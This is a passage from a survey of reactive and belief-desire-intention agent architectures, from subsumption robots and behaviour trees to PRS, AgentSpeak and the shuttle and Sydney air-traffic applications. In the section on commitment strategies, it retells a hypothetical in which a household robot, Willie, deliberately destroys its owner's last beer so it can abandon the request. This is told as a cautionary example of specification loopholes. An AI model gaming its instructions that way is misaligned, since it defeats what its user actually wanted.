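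The robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room full of disk drives. With level 0 alone, it found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways. It hit nothing, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2 added, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room, and it still got there when it had to go round people who walked in front of it.

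The robot could recover from a failed plan without any module having to detect the failure. When faulty sonar readings put the goal behind a wall, the robot drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall. *Avoid* ignores any movement that would take less than a second, so it sent no command. But *Whenlook* responds to idleness whatever its cause, so after a few seconds the robot looked for another corridor and left.

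The demonstration covered two and a half of the eight levels, but the robot coped with moving people at a time when, according to Brooks, most projects indefinitely put off dealing with moving obstacles.

The robot was not purely reactive in the formal sense. *Integrate* stored the distance travelled, *Pathplan* stored a goal, and the heading that *Wander* had chosen six seconds earlier affected where the robot went. With identical sonar readings, it might go north on one occasion and east on another. The 1986 paper calls map-making "of crucial importance". The design is still a reactive architecture, because none of the modules reasons with symbols.

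### Which layer should win

Wooldridge presents a simpler version that really is purely reactive. A behaviour is a pair $(c, a)$, where $c \subseteq P$ is a set of percepts and $a$ is an action. It fires when the current percept is in $c$. The designer also puts all the behaviours in an order of priority, and $b_1 \prec b_2$ means that $b_1$ inhibits $b_2$. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

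1. Find every behaviour that fires on the current percept.
2. Return the action of the one that no other firing behaviour inhibits.
3. If none fires, return *null*.

Choosing an action takes at most about $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of behaviours or the number of percepts, whichever is larger, because the agent may have to compare each behaviour that fires with all the others. Wooldridge notes that the designer can also build the rules into hardware, which then picks an action within nanoseconds. By comparison, the valve-controlling agent in the earlier example took 40 seconds over each proof.

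In Wooldridge's version, lower layers inhibit higher ones, so avoiding obstacles takes priority over everything else, but in Brooks's paper higher layers override lower ones. For example, *Avoid*, in level 1, replaces the commands of *Runaway*, in level 0. This is safe because *Avoid* uses the same obstacle forces as *Runaway*, and nothing in level 1 interferes with the halt signal from *Collide*.

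Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried out the subsumption architecture around 1991, wrote in a passage that Gat quotes that it is sometimes "completely artificial" to call one behaviour higher-level than another, and that a low level should sometimes override a higher one. Suppose a robot has to touch its charger. Docking must override obstacle avoidance, or the robot will never get there. But if a child steps in front of the charger, obstacle avoidance must override docking. No fixed order is right in both cases, so the designer has to rewrite the conditions that trigger the two behaviours until they overlap less, for example by making obstacle avoidance ignore anything that looks like a charger.

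Their main complaint was that the layers aren't really separate. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. This undermines the claim that an engineer can finish a layer and then forget about it. Wooldridge similarly reports that designers can build effective agents with fewer than about ten layers, but that with many more, the interactions between layers become too complex to understand.

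### Robots that leave a trail

Wooldridge's main example of the approach comes from Steels's 1990 paper *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*. A spacecraft lands on a distant planet and releases robots to collect samples of a precious rock. The samples lie in clusters at unknown locations, there is no map, and hills block radio messages between the robots. Steels considered logic-based robots unrealistic for this job because each would have to carry a powerful computer, and no existing vision system could supply the logical description it would need.

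The robots can detect a signal from the spacecraft, which gets weaker with distance. In Wooldridge's version each robot has six rules, with the highest priority first:

1. If you detect an obstacle, change direction.
2. If you are carrying samples and are at the base, drop them.
3. If you are carrying samples and are not at the base, drop 2 crumbs and move up the signal.
4. If you detect a sample, pick it up.
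5. If you sense crumbs, pick up 1 crumb and move down the signal.
6. Otherwise, move at random.

The crumbs are slightly radioactive markers that any robot can detect. Suppose the robots go out one at a time and always follow the same line of squares. The first finds the rocks by chance and drops 2 crumbs on every square on its way back. The next robot follows the trail out, taking 1 crumb from each square, and drops 2 on its return, which leaves 3. Each later successful trip adds 1, so after five successful trips in all there are 6 crumbs on every square. If the rocks then run out, each robot that follows the trail takes 1 crumb per square and drops none, because it has nothing to carry home. After six such trips the trail is gone and the robots search at random again.

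The robots have no memory. In the formal model, each one's action depends only on its present percept, which includes whether it is carrying anything. But the group behaves as if it remembered where the rocks are, because the robots have changed the ground and those changes affect what they do later. A purely reactive agent can therefore respond to past events if it can leave marks in its environment.

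Steels tested the idea in simulation, adding one mechanism at a time, with 100 samples and between 8 and 256 robots. His first robots moved entirely at random. A theorem about random walks guarantees that in a finite space such robots eventually reach every point, but 8 of them needed about 30,000 time steps. Extra robots found the samples sooner but did not shorten the trip home, because each loaded robot still had to find the spacecraft by chance. Adding the signal cut the trip home to the distance between the samples and the spacecraft. With crumbs as well, the whole job took about 2,500 steps with 8 robots and just under 1,000 with 256.

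Most of the remaining waste was in finding the first sample. In one run with 16 robots, nearly every search from about the seventeenth sample onwards took only as long as the trip from the spacecraft to the rocks. Unlike when robots go one at a time, the trail did not grow steadily. In another run, so many empty-handed robots set out along the first trail that they removed much of it, and the loaded robots laid it again on their way back.

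Steels's own robots differ a little from Wooldridge's. Each remembers only whether it is exploring or returning. When there are no samples to collect, they repeatedly spread out until the signal fades and then come back. They also have no rule about which way to follow a trail, and instead move towards the highest concentration of crumbs, which on average is near the rocks.

### What a direct mapping needs to know

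Steels's rules work because a robot can sense everything it needs for its next step from where it is: an obstacle, a sample, a crumb, or the direction of the signal. Wooldridge lists this dependence on local information as a basic problem for purely reactive agents, and his vacuum world shows how serious it can be. The cleaning robot senses only whether there is dirt beneath it, so any fixed rule based on that percept leaves it in the first column.

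Suppose instead that the robot has sensors for its location and heading. It can then follow a table with one action for each combination of the two, below a top-priority rule that it sucks up any dirt it detects. As the route in Wooldridge's own example showed, the table can't tell an outward journey from a return journey through the same square with the same heading. But some routes avoid the problem, such as this one:

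| Square | Arrives facing | Right turns | Leaves facing | Next square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | south | 3 | east | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | east | 3 | north | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | north | 1 | east | (2,1) |
| (2,1) | east | 1 | south | (2,0) |
| (2,0) | south | 2 | north | (2,1) |
| (2,1) | north | 0 | north | (2,2) |
| (2,2) | north | 3 | west | (1,2) |
| (1,2) | west | 0 | west | (0,2) |
| (0,2) | west | 3 | south | (0,1) |
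| (0,1) | south | 0 | south | (0,0) |

The loop takes 26 steps, 10 moves and 16 right turns, and passes through all nine squares. The robot is in the loop from the start, because it begins at (0,0) facing north, one of the positions it turns through there.

The robot has to visit one square twice to cover all nine in a closed loop. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so a closed loop has an even number of moves and cannot visit nine squares exactly once each. The robot passes through (2,1) twice and must leave in a different direction each time. It arrives facing east the first time and north the second, so the table can use its heading to choose the direction, and the robot doesn't need to remember its earlier visit.

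The robot can follow the table's 26 entries without reasoning, but only if it can always sense its location and heading. If it has to keep track of them itself, it is no longer purely reactive. The rule can also be random. A robot that chooses at random between "forward" and "turn" whenever it senses no dirt will eventually reach every square, just as Steels's first robots eventually found every rock. The early models of the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, worked roughly like this. They drove in spirals, followed walls and bounced off obstacles at varying angles, without a map. They cleaned some patches several times, which did no harm.

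### Universal plans, situated automata and Pengi

Brooks wrote his modules by hand, but other researchers wanted a program to work out the mapping in advance. Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987) described a planner that needs only a goal, whereas a classical planner also needs an initial state. Schoppers's planner produces a universal plan, which specifies a reaction to every situation the designer anticipates. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over. A classical plan fails the first time the baby interferes, but a robot with a universal plan looks up its reaction to the new situation and carries on.

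Rosenschein and Kaelbling's situated automata, the compiled agents mentioned earlier, are compiled into circuits. Their theory defines exactly what it means for a circuit to have information about the world, even though it contains no formulas. A part of the machine carries the information that a door is open if the door is open in every possible state of the world in which that part has its present value. A single wire can carry this information when it is on, provided it is never on while the door is shut. One of their programs compiled the perception half of the agent from a description of what its inputs mean, and another compiled the action half from goals and rules for reducing them to simpler goals.

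The compiled agent reacts within a time limit that the designer can prove in advance, but compiling it can take a lot of computation. According to *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, another set of slides for Wooldridge's textbook, compiling a specification in propositional logic is equivalent to an NP-complete problem, and specifications in richer languages are even harder to compile.

Pengi, by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees that chase it. It kept track of a few things by their role in the game, such as the block it was about to kick or the bee chasing it, and a simple circuit chose the next move from these. It had no list of all the bees and blocks with their coordinates. People often cite Pengi as a reactive agent, but Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, denies that it is one, because its visual system remembers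 what it is tracking and so it may act differently on identical sensor readings.

### The argument about size

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that such tables must, in general, grow exponentially with the number of sensors. He assumed that the agent stores its table as an electronic circuit, then compared the number of possible tables with the number of possible circuits.

- With $n$ yes-or-no sensors, there are $2^n$ situations. If the agent has $a$ actions that it can combine freely, it has $2^a$ possible responses to each situation, so there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans.
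- A circuit with $g$ gates has 16 possible types for each gate, and each of its $2g + a$ connections can come from any of $g + n$ signals. So there are at most $16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits of that size.
- The number of circuits must be at least as large as the number of plans, or some plans will have no circuit. Setting the two equal shows that $g$ has to grow roughly as $2^n$.

If the agent only decides whether to act ($a = 1$), the formula gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 and 15 billion for 40. Settling for a less exact choice of action doesn't help much, since even this yes-or-no decision needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

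Ginsberg's test case was nine lettered blocks that the agent must stack to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways, and a universal plan needs an action for each. He also doubted that anyone could list the right reactions to Schoppers's baby. After the baby had moved the first block twice, Ginsberg might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. He accepted approximate tables for activities such as walking or playing a video game, and stored plans for all the reasonably likely situations, but he objected to the idea that an agent could look up everything and never have to think.

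Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that storing reactions trades memory for time, and that he was willing to use more memory than Ginsberg was. He also argued that real planning problems have structure that a designer can use to keep the plan small.

Chapman pointed out that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, most of which have no structure. The same calculation would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. He then wrote Blockhead, a program that solved a harder version of the fruitcake problem with a circuit of 152 gates. In his demonstration, Blockhead copied a stack it was shown, in a scene of 45 blocks that can be arranged in about $10^{56}$ ways.

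Blockhead chooses its actions using a handful of visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. It works as follows:

1. Put a marker on some block, move it down to the table, and then jump it to the right until there is nothing further. It is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Find another block with the same letter, and move anything on top of it to the table.
3. Put that block on the new stack and move the first marker up by one.
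4. If the first marker is now in empty space, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The circuit stays small because Blockhead never records where most of the blocks are. If other blocks are on top of the one it needs, it doesn't matter which ones they are.

Blockhead refutes the claim that the fruitcake problem needs a huge circuit, but it is weaker evidence about agents that map percepts directly to actions, because its markers are a memory and its visual system does much of the processing. In Chapman's program, the visual system also read the positions of the blocks straight from the simulation instead of processing an image. Ginsberg had already raised this kind of objection to a solution by Nils Nilsson, which relied on sensors that reported how much of "fruitcake" was already in place. Chapman replied that his visual operations, apart from reading letters, are general-purpose and that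 there is evidence for them in human vision.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from cached plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. A 1996 theorem supports his doubts about pure reactive plans. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström proved that some families of planning problems have no universal plans that are small, fast and complete (reaching the goal whenever it is reachable). The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and complexity theorists think a collapse is very unlikely.

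For each $n$, their proof defines one set of actions and one goal. The starting state encodes a logical formula with $n$ variables, and the actions assign true or false to the variables and mark the parts of the formula that this makes true. The goal is reachable exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and no solution takes more than $8n^3 + 2n$ steps. A small, fast and complete universal plan would therefore quickly determine whether any formula of size $n$ can be made true, and a theorem of Karp and Lipton from 1982 shows that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. These planning problems have plenty of structure, so structure does not guarantee that such a plan exists.

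Completeness is easy to achieve if the system can be either large or slow. A table with a row for every state is fast but huge, and a planner that works out only the next step is small but slow. Schoppers described this trade-off, and neither extreme suits a robot.

Brooks's subsumption architecture avoids the problem differently, by giving each behaviour its own table that covers only a few sensors. One table for 40 yes-or-no sensors has about a trillion rows, but ten behaviours that each read four sensors need only 160 rows between them, plus a rule for which behaviour takes priority. This works as long as the right action depends on only a few sensors at a time. That may not hold in Ginsberg's baby example, where the best response could depend on where the baby is, whose baby it is and whether the bathroom door locks.

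### Brooks, Kirsh and the robot that fetched cans

By 1991 Brooks's claims had become much more general. In his essay *Intelligence without Representation* he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and perceive a changing world, but comparatively little time to go from there to reasoning and language. He concluded that perception and movement are the hard part. In his view, a robot should use the world as its own model, sensing it again whenever it needs information. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he added that computer design had pushed researchers towards models of thought unlike anything in biology.

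David Kirsh answered him the same year in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning if an animal's perception is tuned to the right features of its surroundings. But he argued that a creature without concepts is limited, because some activities depend on things it cannot currently sense, such as taking precautions against a future danger, predicting what somebody else will do, or following a new recipe. Concepts also make learning easier, because a creature that has the concept of a cup can apply what it learned from one cup to all the others.

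The two positions are compatible for a robot that has to cross a room. They conflict over Brooks's belief that more layers of the same kind would eventually produce human-level intelligence. He had no proof, and his case depended on what the next robots could do. Even crossing a room can require some memory. Gat points out that sonar sometimes bounces off a smooth wall without returning, so the wall seems to disappear. A robot that relies only on its current readings may then drive into it.

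The most ambitious of these robots was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory. It was built to wander around the offices, find empty soda cans and take them away, a task that Brooks had put first on his list of possible jobs in 1985. Its behaviours barely communicated with each other. One drove the robot up to things that looked like tables, and another centred it on things that looked like cans. The arm reached out when the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. If somebody took the can away at the last moment, Herbert had no stored plan to correct, and it went on to whatever its sensors triggered next.

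Gat calls Herbert's abilities impressive even by the standards of 1998, and says no other subsumption robot had matched it since. But the robot was very unreliable, and he found no record of it ever retrieving a can flawlessly. He suspects that the architecture had reached its limit because it gives the designer no good way to manage complexity. Gat had worked on a rival design, and one robot is a small sample, but Hartley and Pipitone ran into the same problem with their own controller. From about 1989, several groups kept fast reactive behaviours in the bottom layer of their robots and put slower programs above them.

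### Behaviour trees

Rules of this kind are still in everyday use, mostly as behaviour trees. Game developers popularised these trees in the 2000s to control characters, notably in *Halo 2*, and roboticists then adopted them. The leaves of the tree are conditions ("is the battery low?") and actions ("drive to the charger"). The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each node returns success, failure or "still running". A *sequence* node tries its branches in order and stops at the first that does not succeed. A *fallback* node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running.

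A fallback node whose branches each consist of a condition followed by an action is a prioritised list of rules, like Wooldridge's. Steels's six rules fit directly into such a tree. Unlike in subsumption, every branch has the same simple interface, so a designer can move or replace one without rewiring the others. This addresses much of Hartley and Pipitone's complaint about modularity. The designer must still choose an order of priority, but the same behaviour can appear in several places in the tree with a different priority in each.

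Nav2, the standard navigation software for robots that run on the ROS 2 platform, is built around a behaviour tree. By default it plans a new path about once a second and follows the latest one. If that fails, it tries a series of remedies, such as clearing its record of obstacles, spinning on the spot, waiting and backing up. The path planner searches a map, while the reactive rules decide when to plan and what to do if planning fails. By 2025 researchers were also using large language models to write behaviour trees from a description of a task, which a person can read before the robot runs them.

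A tree that rechecks its conditions on every pass can keep switching back and forth between two actions, a problem that Brooks's timers partly prevented. For example, a robot that charges whenever its battery is below 20 per cent and otherwise works will drive to the charger at 19 per cent, leave at 20, and turn back almost at once. Designers fix this by adding a little memory, so that once the robot has started charging, it continues until the battery is full.

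## Beliefs, desires and intentions, 1987 to 1996

Wooldridge's third class, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, grew out of a theory of human action that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that an intention is a separate state of mind with its own part in reasoning, whereas most philosophers had treated it as some combination of beliefs and desires. His theory centres on how people stick to decisions they have already made. A robot that keeps charging until its battery is full shows the same kind of persistence.

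Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, another set of slides for Wooldridge's textbook, quotes Bratman's example of playing basketball in the afternoon. While Bratman only wants to play, that desire has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and when the afternoon comes he normally just plays.

Wooldridge explains what intentions do through a graduate who decides to become an academic:

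- The intention leads to action. She applies for PhD places, and if one university turns her down she tries another.
- It persists. She keeps it until she becomes an academic, comes to believe she never will, or loses her reason for wanting it. If she was hoping for an easy life, she may drop it on finding out that academics have to teach.
- It rules out conflicting options. She stops considering a life of nightly parties.
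- It supports further planning. She can look for a flat near a university on the assumption that she will be working at one.

### Deciding with limited time

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into a design for a machine. They started from a gap between decision theory and AI planning. Decision theorists explained how to choose the best of several alternatives but assumed that the alternatives were already known. Planners such as STRIPS worked out how to reach a goal, but their designers assumed that the world would not change in the meantime. A real agent has to do both, and the world may change while it thinks.

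Having a plan reduces how much an agent has to think. Someone who plans to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, and can ignore any option that would make her miss it. A plan can be incomplete. She can decide to buy a book today and leave the route and the method of payment for later, which is sensible because she can't foresee much of the detail anyway. A partial plan also rules out fewer options. Spending all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan merely to buy it. She must still fill in the missing steps in time to carry them out.

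Their design, which became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), works as follows:

1. One process proposes ways to fill in the agent's existing plans. Another proposes options in response to changes in the world.
2. A compatibility filter removes the options that conflict with existing plans.
3. An override mechanism lets some conflicting options through anyway, if they meet conditions that the designer has set.
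4. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options, and the winners become intentions.

The filter only helps if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it avoids. One suggestion was to check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a program can do quickly in many cases. A filter this quick will make mistakes. It may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict, or "clogged" and block options that don't.

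The override is the hard part. Bratman and his co-authors imagine a repair robot called Rosie, which sets off to fix a terminal's display with a replacement picture tube. What it finds on arrival determines whether it should think again:

| What the robot finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast off | Yes | It turns the contrast up and saves a tube |
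| It could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better than replacing it | Yes | It repairs the tube, but the thinking cost more than the improvement was worth |
| It could repair the old tube, but the tube will soon fail again | Yes | It replaces the tube as planned, and has wasted time |
| A spare tube that is worse than the one it brought | No | It loses nothing |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, and quick to compare | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement |
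| A spare tube that is slightly better, but slow to compare | No | It was right to carry on, because comparing them would have held up more important work |

An agent is cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it doesn't. No override can be right every time, because if the robot could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without deliberating. The designer can only choose conditions that work well on the whole. If tubes are expensive, it may be worth reconsidering whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, even though this will sometimes waste time. Experiments from 1990 onwards measured how cautious or bold an agent should be in different environments.

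Bratman returned to the question in a later paper on the stability of intention. He thought a designer of machine planners might reasonably judge general habits by their overall results and then judge each decision by those habits. He accepted this approach for people only in a restricted form.

### Wooldridge's loop

Wooldridge simplifies this design to seven components. Three are sets: the agent's current beliefs $B$, its desires $D$ (the options now open to it) and its intentions $I$. The other four are functions. $\text{Bel}$, $\text{Des}$ and $\text{Int}$ are the sets of all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. $P$ and $A$ are the percepts and actions of the formal model, and $\wp$ means "the set of all subsets of".

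| Function | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| brf | $\wp(\text{Bel}) \times P \to \wp(\text{Bel})$ | Revises the beliefs in the light of a new percept |
| options | $\wp(\text{Bel}) \times \wp(\text{Int}) \to \wp(\text{Des})$ | Generates options, including ways to carry out existing intentions |
| filter | $\wp(\text{Bel}) \times \wp(\text{Des}) \times \wp(\text{Int}) \to \wp(\text{Int})$ | Drops, keeps and adopts intentions |
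| execute | $\wp(\text{Int}) \to A$ | Returns an action that the agent intends and can do at once |

The *filter* function covers deliberation, or deciding which goals to pursue. The *options* function covers means-ends reasoning, or deciding how to achieve a goal already chosen. For a percept $p$, the agent runs these four lines, as Wooldridge prints them:

1. `B := brf(B, p)`
2. `D := options(D, I)`
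3. `I := filter(B, D, I)`
4. `return execute(I)`

The second line contains a slip. By its definition, *options* takes beliefs and intentions, but here it receives desires and intentions. Payne's slides have `options(B, I)`, which is correct. The difference matters because of a constraint that Wooldridge puts on the filter:

$$\text{filter}(B, D, I) \subseteq I \cup D$$

Every intention must be either an old intention or a current option. If the agent generates its options without using its beliefs, nothing it learns can lead to a new option or intention.

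In the terms of the formal model, the whole procedure is a state-based agent because it reads and changes the stored sets $B$ and $I$. Wooldridge nevertheless gives it the type $P \to A$, which looks like the type of a purely reactive agent.

### The cleaning robot with intentions

Suppose the cleaning robot now has a map of its nine squares, keeps track of its position and heading, and can receive radio reports of dirt elsewhere. It is at (2,0), facing north, with no intentions. Its filter adds a second square to its intentions only if that square is on the way to the first. To keep the example short, assume that one call of *options* produces everything from the goal down to the next action. As Wooldridge suggests, the robot keeps its intentions in a stack, with the most general at the bottom and the most immediate on top.

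| Cycle | Percept or report | Beliefs | Options | Intention stack, from the bottom | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report: dirt at (2,2) | At (2,0), facing north; dirt at (2,2) | clean (2,2); reach (2,2); forward | clean (2,2), reach (2,2), forward | forward |
| 2 | Report: dirt at (0,1) | At (2,1), facing north; dirt at (2,2) and (0,1) | forward; clean (0,1) | clean (2,2), reach (2,2), forward | forward |
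| 3 | Dirt beneath | At (2,2), facing north; dirt at (2,2) and (0,1) | suck; clean (0,1) | clean (2,2), suck | suck |
| 4 | Nothing | At (2,2), facing north; dirt at (0,1) | clean (0,1); reach (0,1); turn | clean (0,1), reach (0,1), turn | turn |
| 5 | Report: dirt at (1,1) | At (2,2), facing east; dirt at (0,1) and (1,1) | clean (1,1); reach (1,1); turn | clean (0,1), reach (0,1), clean (1,1), reach (1,1), turn | turn |

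In cycle 2 the robot receives a report about (0,1) but doesn't go there, because it already intends to clean (2,2). Cleaning both squares takes nine more actions if it finishes (2,2) first and twelve if it goes to (0,1) first. The report stays among its beliefs and produces an option on every cycle until the robot is free to adopt that option.

In cycle 4 the robot believes that (2,2) is clean, so the filter drops that intention and adopts the waiting option. In cycle 5 the robot learns of dirt at (1,1), which is on its route to (0,1), so it pushes a second job onto the stack above the first. After it cleans (1,1), the upper intentions come off the stack and the robot continues to (0,1).

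The robot starts with no desires or intentions, so with line 2 as printed, the report of dirt at (2,2) would change only its beliefs. It would never move unless its *options* function proposed jobs regardless of the reports it received.

### How long to keep an intention

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three strategies for keeping intentions. They differ in what makes the agent give one up:

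- Under blind commitment, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- Under single-minded commitment, it also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible.
- Under open-minded commitment, it keeps the intention until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

Suppose the robot intends to clean (0,1) and somebody puts a heavy cabinet there. A blindly committed robot keeps trying to reach the square, while a single-minded one stops as soon as it knows about the cabinet. If instead the owner tells the robot not to bother because painters are coming tomorrow, a single-minded robot cleans the square anyway, since it still can, but an open-minded robot drops the job. The open-minded robot would also drop the job because of the cabinet, since an agent in Rao and Georgeff's system can't have a goal it believes to be impossible.

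The slides *Practical Reasoning*, also for Wooldridge's textbook, describe open-minded commitment as keeping an intention for as long as the agent believes it is possible. This description is hard to tell apart from single-minded commitment, and it leaves out the change of goals that the 1991 definition was about.

These rules limit when an agent may abandon an intention, but an agent can still cheat. Payne retells a story about a household robot called Willie by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who had published their own logic of intention in 1990. Asked for a beer, the first model never brings one, because it has decided to do something else. The second brings a beer even after its owner has said "never mind". The third fetches the owner's last bottle and deliberately smashes it, because its specification allows it to drop a commitment that has become impossible, and without the bottle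 it can't bring a beer.

### What the logics add

Rao and Georgeff wrote the three strategies as axioms. For a condition $\varphi$, such as "square (0,1) is clean", single-minded commitment is

$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi) \supset \text{inevitable}\big(\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)\;\mathsf{U}\;(\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

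Here $\supset$ means "implies", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". "Inevitable" means on every possible future, and "optional" means on at least one. So an agent that intends to bring about $\varphi$ keeps that intention until it believes $\varphi$ or stops believing that $\varphi$ is possible. The formula for blind commitment omits the part after $\vee$, and the formula for open-minded commitment has $\text{GOAL}$ instead of $\text{BEL}$ in that part.

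Axioms like these let a designer prove things about an agent. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved whatever it intends. The proof needs only two axioms: the agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and no agent keeps an intention for ever. They point out that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof never uses the axiom that connects intentions with actions, so the theorem holds whether or not the agent acts on its intention. A more useful theorem covers single-minded agents that do only what they intend and don't lose the relevant beliefs. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will succeed.

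The logics also allow an agent to intend an action without intending its expected side effects. Someone may intend to have a tooth filled and be certain that it will hurt, without intending the pain. Rao and Georgeff represent beliefs by a set of possible worlds, each one a branching tree of futures, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. Goals and intentions have their own sets of worlds. For every belief world there must be a goal world that contains only the branches the agent wants. But there can also be goal worlds that match no belief world, and in one of these the filling may be painless. The filling then happens in every goal world, but the pain is missing from at least one, so the pain is not a goal. Intentions work similarly. Cohen and Levesque had instead required every goal world to be a belief world, which forced their agents to adopt inevitable facts as goals.

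Like most logics of this type, Rao and Georgeff's has the unrealistic consequence that the agent believes and intends every logical truth, however complicated.

### Plans from a library

Because proofs can take any amount of time, *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) recommended theorem provers only for reasoning about an agent before it runs. The agent itself could use a simpler design, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had developed at SRI in the mid-1980s.

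PRS stores beliefs as simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". It doesn't search for plans as STRIPS did, but looks them up in a library that people have written. Each plan has a trigger, a context in which it applies, and a body of steps. One plan from an air traffic system, which Ljungberg and Lucas (1992), in *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System*, reproduce, looks like this in words:

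- trigger: an aircraft has arrived at a checkpoint;
- context: the agent has an estimated arrival time and a limit on acceptable error;
- body: work out the difference between the actual and estimated times; if it is within the limit, stop; otherwise, construct a new plan for the aircraft.

"Construct a new plan" is a subgoal that triggers other plans in the library. It resembles a subroutine call, but it specifies what the agent should achieve, and the agent chooses a method when it reaches that step. Georgeff points out that an ordinary subroutine runs without any record of why it is running. A stored goal lets a program look for another method when one fails, just as someone who misses a train can find another way because she remembers where she was going.

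PRS can have several stacks of intentions at once, some of them waiting for an event. It uses special "metalevel" plans to choose which to work on. While carrying out one plan, it still detects any new event within a fixed time.

PRS doesn't force an agent to behave as Bratman recommends. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a late-1990s panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Pollack distinguished three things that people tend to confuse: any model that uses beliefs, desires and intentions; models such as IRMA, in which existing intentions limit what the agent considers; and PRS, a programming tool that can implement either.

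In 1996 Anand Rao turned the core of PRS into a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L). Three of the plans for a cleaning robot might be:

```
+dirt(X,Y) : true <- !reach(X,Y); suck.
+!reach(X,Y) : at(X,Y) <- true.
+!reach(X,Y) : not at(X,Y) <- !step_towards(X,Y); !reach(X,Y).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the part between the colon and the arrow is the context, and the rest is the body. `+dirt(X,Y)` means the agent has just come to believe there is dirt at square (X,Y), and `!` marks a goal. So when the robot learns of dirt, it steps towards the square until it arrives, then sucks up the dirt.

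On each cycle, the interpreter does the following:

1. Pick an event, such as a new belief or a new subgoal.
2. Find the plans whose trigger matches the event and whose context is true, and choose one.
3. If the event came from outside, start a new intention stack with this plan. If it is a subgoal, put the plan on top of the stack it came from.
4. Choose one of the stacks and carry out its next step.

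These three plans have a flaw that the robot in the table avoided. If two reports arrive, the robot has two intention stacks. Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner developed Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended version of the language, in the 2000s. By default, Jason takes a step from each stack in turn, so the robot may keep moving towards (2,2) and then back towards (0,1) without reaching either. The programmer has to prevent this, for example by marking the cleaning plan as one that other intentions can't interrupt.

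### Space shuttle faults

The best-known applications of PRS were in spaceflight and air traffic control. Around 1990, Georgeff and Ingrand applied it to the small thrusters that turn the space shuttle (*Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*). Astronauts dealt with thruster faults by following written procedures, which translated well into a plan library. One copy of PRS held the procedures, and another handled the sensors and valves.

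In one test, a pressure sensor on a tank stuck at 170 pounds per square inch, although the true pressure was a normal 245. This set off a low-pressure alarm, and the copy with the procedures requested the real pressure from the other. If the second copy had answered immediately, it would have averaged the tank's two sensors and returned 207. But it had detected that the sensors disagreed, and a metalevel plan put safety checks ahead of requests. The second copy waited a few seconds in case the disagreement was temporary, rejected the sensor whose reading was outside normal limits, and then replied that the pressure was 245. The first copy concluded that the alarm was false.

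Wooldridge counts the shuttle system among the most demanding agent applications of its time, but Georgeff and Ingrand tested it on a simulator they had built. They wrote that critical research problems had to be solved before it would be reliable enough for real space operations. Another NASA project, *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation*, aimed to evaluate PRS on faults in the shuttle's robot arm, with the goal of using it on the planned space station.

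### Landing aircraft at Sydney

OASIS helped controllers decide the order in which aircraft landed at Sydney. Each approaching aircraft had its own agent, which predicted its landing time, compared the prediction with radar data and suggested instructions for the pilot. Other agents ordered the landings, estimated the wind, checked that aircraft stayed far enough apart, and interacted with the human controller, who made the final decisions. *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* (Australian Aviation, 1991) reported that the project had come up in the federal parliament.

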